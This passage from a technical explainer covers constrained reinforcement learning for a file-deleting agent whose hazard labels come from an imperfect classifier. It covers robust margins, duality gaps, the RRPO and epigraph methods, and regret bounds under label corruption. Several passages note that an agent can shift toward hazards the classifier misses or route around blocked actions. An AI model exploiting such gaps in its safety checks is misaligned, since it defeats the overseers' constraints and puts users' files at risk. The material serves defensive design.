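The designer can put the same two cautious rates into the formula for corrected labels, which is the better choice when episodes vary in length. The agent still has some incentive to stop early, because safe steps keep a small positive cost on average. If α is really 1.5% and β is 10%, a safe step has an average corrected cost of 0.017, compared with 1.5 for a hazardous one.

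### When only the costs are uncertain

A single interval for β is of little use if the classifier catches most harmful deletions but no harmful scripts. The designer can instead keep a separate interval for the true cost of each kind of action. The task then becomes a robust constrained MDP, in which the policy must satisfy the constraint under every model in a set of possible models. The models can differ in their costs, their dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead to new states), or both.

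Suppose that only the costs are uncertain, and that the cost of each state-action pair lies in its own interval. A policy can't visit a state a negative number of times, so its total cost is highest when every cost is at the upper end of its interval. The designer therefore adds a margin to each estimated cost to reach that upper end. This leaves an ordinary constrained problem, and the multiplier works as before.

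This helps with the file agent's scripts, which correction couldn't handle because the classifier never flagged them. If reviewers check 30 randomly chosen script runs and find nothing destroyed, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 10% of runs are destructive. The designer can then assign every script run a cost of 0.10, whatever the classifier's label. Under a limit of 2, the agent can run up to 20 scripts per episode if it does nothing else hazardous. After 300 checks without a destructive run, the assigned cost falls to 0.01, and the limit no longer restricts scripts in a 200-action episode.

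If the designer computes such bounds for 20 kinds of action at 95% confidence, on average one of them will be too low. Computing each bound at 99.75% confidence keeps the chance that any of them is too low to at most 5%, but requires about twice as many checks.

Separate margins are too cautious when the costs can't all reach their upper bounds at once. Suppose an agent has two clean-up scripts, A and B. Each could be destructive in up to 5% of runs, but a joint audit shows that the two rates add up to at most 6%. If the agent runs each script 20 times, separate margins give a worst case of 40 × 0.05 = 2.0 expected hazards, while the joint bound gives 20 × 0.06 = 1.2. If it runs only A, 40 times, the worst case is still 2.0. Splitting the runs is safer because the two scripts can't both have a 5% rate.

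As the example illustrates, worst-case cost is in general a convex function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. With fixed dynamics, one policy can reproduce the average visits of any two others. Its cost is then the average of theirs under every possible cost function, so its worst-case cost is no higher than the average of their worst cases. Standard convex optimisation therefore applies. Strong duality holds for any convex set of costs if at least one policy has a worst-case cost strictly below d, as an agent that leaves all files alone does. The best reward under the constraint then equals the value of the Lagrangian at the best λ, so searching for the right multiplier gives up no reward.

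Training needs an extra step to find the worst cost function, which now depends on the policy. When the agent mostly runs A, training should assign a cost of 0.05 to A and 0.01 to B, and the reverse when it mostly runs B. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, prove that repeatedly improving the policy against the current worst cost function gets arbitrarily close to the lowest worst-case cost. The proof requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state. In theory, halving the error can take 16 times as many updates.

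### When the dynamics are uncertain too

A designer may know the cost of losing each file but not which files a script will delete. The uncertainty is then in the dynamics, and the argument from averages fails. Early methods still used the multiplier λ. According to *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024), Mankowitz and colleagues in 2020 and two other groups between 2020 and 2022 combined worst-case performance with λ times the worst-case constraint, without a proof that the result solves the original problem.

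*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which strong duality doesn't hold. There are two states, which we can think of as working and making a backup. Working earns a reward of 1 per step, and a backup earns nothing. While working, the agent can carry on or request a backup, and a request succeeds with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. After a backup, the agent returns to work. Each step counts half as much as the one before it (γ = 0.5), and the constraint requires a minimum discounted number of backups.

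The two goals have opposite worst cases. Reward is lowest if requests succeed 75% of the time, because backups interrupt work, while the backup requirement is hardest to meet if they succeed 25% of the time. If x is the probability that a working agent requests a backup, the worst-case values are

reward = 1 / (0.5 + 0.1875x)

backups = 0.125x / (0.5 + 0.0625x)

Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a requirement of 1, but by their own formula no policy can guarantee more than 2/9, so that version has no solution. A requirement of 0.1 still makes their point:

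| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case backups | Lagrangian at λ = 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never request a backup | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| Request with probability 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
| Always request a backup | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The middle policy is the best one that meets the requirement, but no multiplier makes it optimal. "Never" has the highest Lagrangian when λ is below 2.45, and "always" has the highest when λ is above it. At λ = 2.45, both have a higher Lagrangian than the middle policy. An ideal learner would never request a backup until λ passed 2.45, then always request one until λ fell back below it. The duality gap is the difference between 1.755 and 1.727, or about 0.027.

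The gap disappears if the agent may choose at random before each episode, following "always" 45% of the time and "never" otherwise. This mixture meets the requirement on average and earns 1.755. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 paper that restores strong duality by similar randomisation, but they want a single policy that randomises at each step.

### Two methods without a multiplier

Ma and colleagues' own method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), works on one goal at a time. At each iteration, it estimates the policy's worst-case reward and worst-case constraint values, then does one of the following:

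- If a constraint falls short by more than a tolerance, it updates the policy to improve that constraint alone.
- If the constraints hold but the reward is clearly below the best recorded so far, it updates the policy to improve the reward.
- If both are acceptable, it saves the policy and records its reward as the new target.

The published pseudocode has no policy update in the last case, so a working implementation presumably also takes a step towards higher reward there.

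The guarantee assumes accurate worst-case estimates and a policy that keeps visiting every state. After T iterations, the gap between the reward and the best possible is at most about 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest difference between any two of the possible dynamics. The policy can also miss the constraint by up to an amount of the same form. More training doesn't remove the c term, which the researchers added after reviewers found an error in an earlier version. The term can be large because one step in the proof multiplies the difference in how often the agent visits each state by 2/(1 − γ)², which is 20,000 at the γ = 0.99 used in the experiments. If rewards are between 0 and 1, returns at that γ can't exceed 100, so a difference of half a percent makes the step uninformative.

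The experiments are more encouraging. On a small grid, the agent trained without slipping and was then tested on slippery ground. RRPO learned a longer but safer path, while a similar method that ignored the uncertainty took the shortest path and risked violating the constraint. In Mountain Car, a standard control task, Ma and colleagues limited the car's speed and raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003 for the worst case. RRPO had a much lower cost than the non-robust method. On a robust version of HalfCheetah with an energy limit, RRPO also outperformed a robust method that uses a multiplier.

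The 2024 paper by Kitamura and colleagues identifies a second problem with the multiplier. Even at the right λ, training can get stuck, because the direction that improves the objective under one set of dynamics can exactly cancel the direction that improves the constraint under another. The paper proves that this can happen with only two possible dynamics, leaving the policy worse than the optimum by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)), or about 1.7 at γ = 0.9.

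Its alternative, the epigraph method, turns the objective into another limit. Since the paper minimises costs, the question becomes: what is the smallest b for which some policy keeps its worst-case objective cost within b and satisfies all the other constraints? The method works as follows:

1. Pick a value of b in the middle of the possible range.
2. Train a policy by always reducing whichever worst-case cost exceeds its limit the most.
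3. If the policy meets all the limits, lower b. Otherwise raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the range each time.

Each policy update uses only one cost, so the objective and the constraint can't cancel each other. The paper's main claim was that the method would always find a nearly optimal policy in a manageable number of steps, but an erratum now states that this result is incorrect. The second step can also get stuck, as the 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues shows in an example with three states and two possible dynamics. Always choosing one action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and always choosing the other has a cost of 0.1. Every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, so training that starts at that policy doesn't leave it.

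The 2026 paper proves that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard, even if the worst-case cost of any given policy is easy to compute. No known algorithm therefore solves every case in a reasonable time. With several constraints, it is NP-hard just to decide whether any policy satisfies them all, even if the dynamics of each state and action vary independently. If there is only one hazard limit and the uncertainty is independent in this way, dynamic programming can still find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, which shows whether the limit is achievable.

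The epigraph method may still be useful in practice. In randomly generated environments with five constraints, it found policies that met the limits at a low objective cost, with and without uncertain dynamics. The Lagrangian versions failed to find such policies in some settings. However, these environments were small and may not have included the worst cases that hardness results describe.

### What noisy labels allow a learner to guarantee

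The worst-case methods assume the intervals are known. Learning theorists study how much reward an agent loses, and how often it exceeds the cost limit, when it estimates costs while acting.

A theorem of Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, covers noise that averages out. It considers T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, under these assumptions:

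- The dynamics are unknown but don't change.
- The costs in each episode are an independent draw from one fixed distribution, with values between 0 and 1.
- The learner starts with a policy that it knows to be at least m below every cost limit.

Then, with high probability, the expected cost is within the limits in every single episode. The regret, which is the total reward lost compared with the best policy that respects the limits, is at most of the order of

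H²S√(AT)/m + HS³A/m

apart from logarithmic factors. The reward may even change arbitrarily between episodes, but the distribution of the costs may not.

The algorithm, which comes from earlier work, keeps the expected cost within the limit by choosing at random between a known safe policy and a new one. Suppose the limit is 25, the safe policy costs at most 15, and a promising new policy might cost as much as 45. The algorithm follows the safe policy with probability (45 − 25)/(45 − 15) = 2/3 and the new one otherwise, for an expected cost of at most 25. Once more data lower the pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost to 30, the probability of using the safe policy falls to 1/3.

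The safety guarantee applies from the first episode, but for H = 10, S = 100, A = 2 and m = 1, the bound on lost reward falls below the largest possible loss only after more than five million episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Zuo and Stradi present a second algorithm for cases where the starting policy is only just safe. It first finds a policy with at least half the largest available margin, then relies on that policy instead. If m is 1 and the largest margin is 10, this reduces the part of the bound that grows with √T about tenfold. They prove that no algorithm that is always safe can improve the bound's dependence on T and the two margins by more than logarithmic factors.

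Random label flips with fixed rates satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because each labelled cost still has a fixed mean. But the theorem then bounds the labelled cost, not the true cost, so collecting more data averages out the noise without correcting the bias that the flips introduce.

If the designer replaces the limit of 25 with the safe limit of 19.9, the theorem again guarantees that, with high probability, the true cost is at most 25 in every episode, as long as the rates are within their intervals. Label errors also reduce the margin m. A hazard-free starting policy has a margin of 25 with correct labels, but only 4.9 under the safe limit if α is 1.5%. This makes the bound on lost reward about five times as large.

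### A bounded amount of corruption

Label errors can be temporary, as when an update breaks the classifier for a week. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, study such errors in bandit problems, where the learner repeatedly chooses among a few options and its choices have no later consequences. Their measure of corruption, C, is the total difference, over all rounds and options, between the expected cost labels and a single fixed set of costs, chosen to make that total as small as possible.

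If the learner sees the labels of every option after each round, both the regret and the total violation over T rounds are at most on the order of √T + C. Safe rounds don't offset unsafe ones in this total. Ignoring constants and logarithms, C = 200 raises the bound over 10,000 rounds from 100 to 300. If an error recurs in 1% of rounds, C grows in proportion to T, and the bound no longer guarantees that the average violation shrinks to zero.

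The file agent sees a label only for the action it takes. In that case, the bound on violations keeps the same form, but the bound on regret becomes √T + C√T. With the same numbers, the regret bound exceeds 20,000, but the agent can't lose more than 10,000 over 10,000 rounds, so only the violation bound remains informative.

Fewer results are specific to constrained MDPs. Stradi and colleagues report that a 2025 paper obtained bounds of √T + C for both regret and violation in this setting too. However, C in that paper also counts changes in the reward, so the bounds are useless if the reward changes arbitrarily, even when the cost labels are perfect. The method is also complicated, since it runs many copies of an algorithm with different guesses for C.

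None of this covers permanent labeling errors. For each option, the fixed cost that fits best is the median of its labels over time. If the labels are right in most rounds, the median is the true cost, and C measures the temporary errors. If the classifier always labels scripts safe, the median for scripts is zero and so is C. The bounds are then as good as with perfect labels, but they apply to a constraint that excludes scripts.

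Preference labels show a similar pattern. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, find that regret grows linearly with C when an attacker can flip up to C comparisons. Their learner gives less weight to comparisons it is still very uncertain about, because flipped labels do the most damage there. They learn a reward without any constraint, so the result applies to constrained learning only by analogy. It does suggest that corruption is more harmful when the objective focuses on rare bad outcomes. When the objective is the average of the worst 5% of episodes instead of all of them, the corruption term in their bound is 20 times as large, while the term for ordinary noise is only about 4.5 times as large.

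These results make different assumptions about how the policy can affect label errors. The safe limit from intervals assumes the policy can't change α or β. If the agent can move to hazards that the labels miss, β_high has to cover the rate after the move, which was 90% in the three-action example. Separate bounds for each kind of action allow the policy to shift between kinds, provided every bound is correct. In Zuo and Stradi's theorem, the policy can't change how a given action is labelled, but it can choose actions with favourable errors, and the guarantee covers only the labels. The corruption results allow malicious errors, but the bounds are useful only if the total error is small.

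### Choosing a response

Blocking an action requires no evidence about how often it is hazardous, whereas correction, margins and better labels all require some. The file agent's system could refuse to run scripts, or run them only on a copy of the folder. The agent loses the harmless uses too, so blocking makes the most sense when the harm would be severe or nobody can check enough cases. A limit on average cost is also unsuitable when even one occurrence is unacceptable.

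A block should depend on a simple property of the action, such as which program it starts. If the classifier decides what to block, the actions it misses still get through. The designer also has to check for substitutes, because an agent that can't run scripts might delete the same files through another program.

| Situation | Response | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The error rates are similar for all kinds of action, and an audit has measured both precisely | Correct the labels, or the limit if episodes have a fixed length | Whether the rates change as the policy changes |
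| The rates are uncertain, but a hazard-free agent meets the safe limit even at α_high | Add a margin by using the safe limit | Whether the lost reward would justify a larger audit |
| A hazard-free agent could exceed the safe limit | Get better labels, starting with a more precise α | Whether α_high − α_low is at most (1 − α_low − β_high)d/H |
| The classifier misses one kind of action, but reviewers can judge it | Add a margin by charging each use the upper bound from an audit | Whether the audited cases resemble what the agent does now |
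| The labels were wrong for a limited time | Get better labels by relabelling or discarding the affected episodes | Whether λ needs a reset |
| Reviewers can't judge the action or can't check enough cases | Block the action until better evidence exists | Whether the agent can cause the same harm another way |
| A single occurrence would be unacceptable | Block the action permanently | Whether the block works without the classifier |
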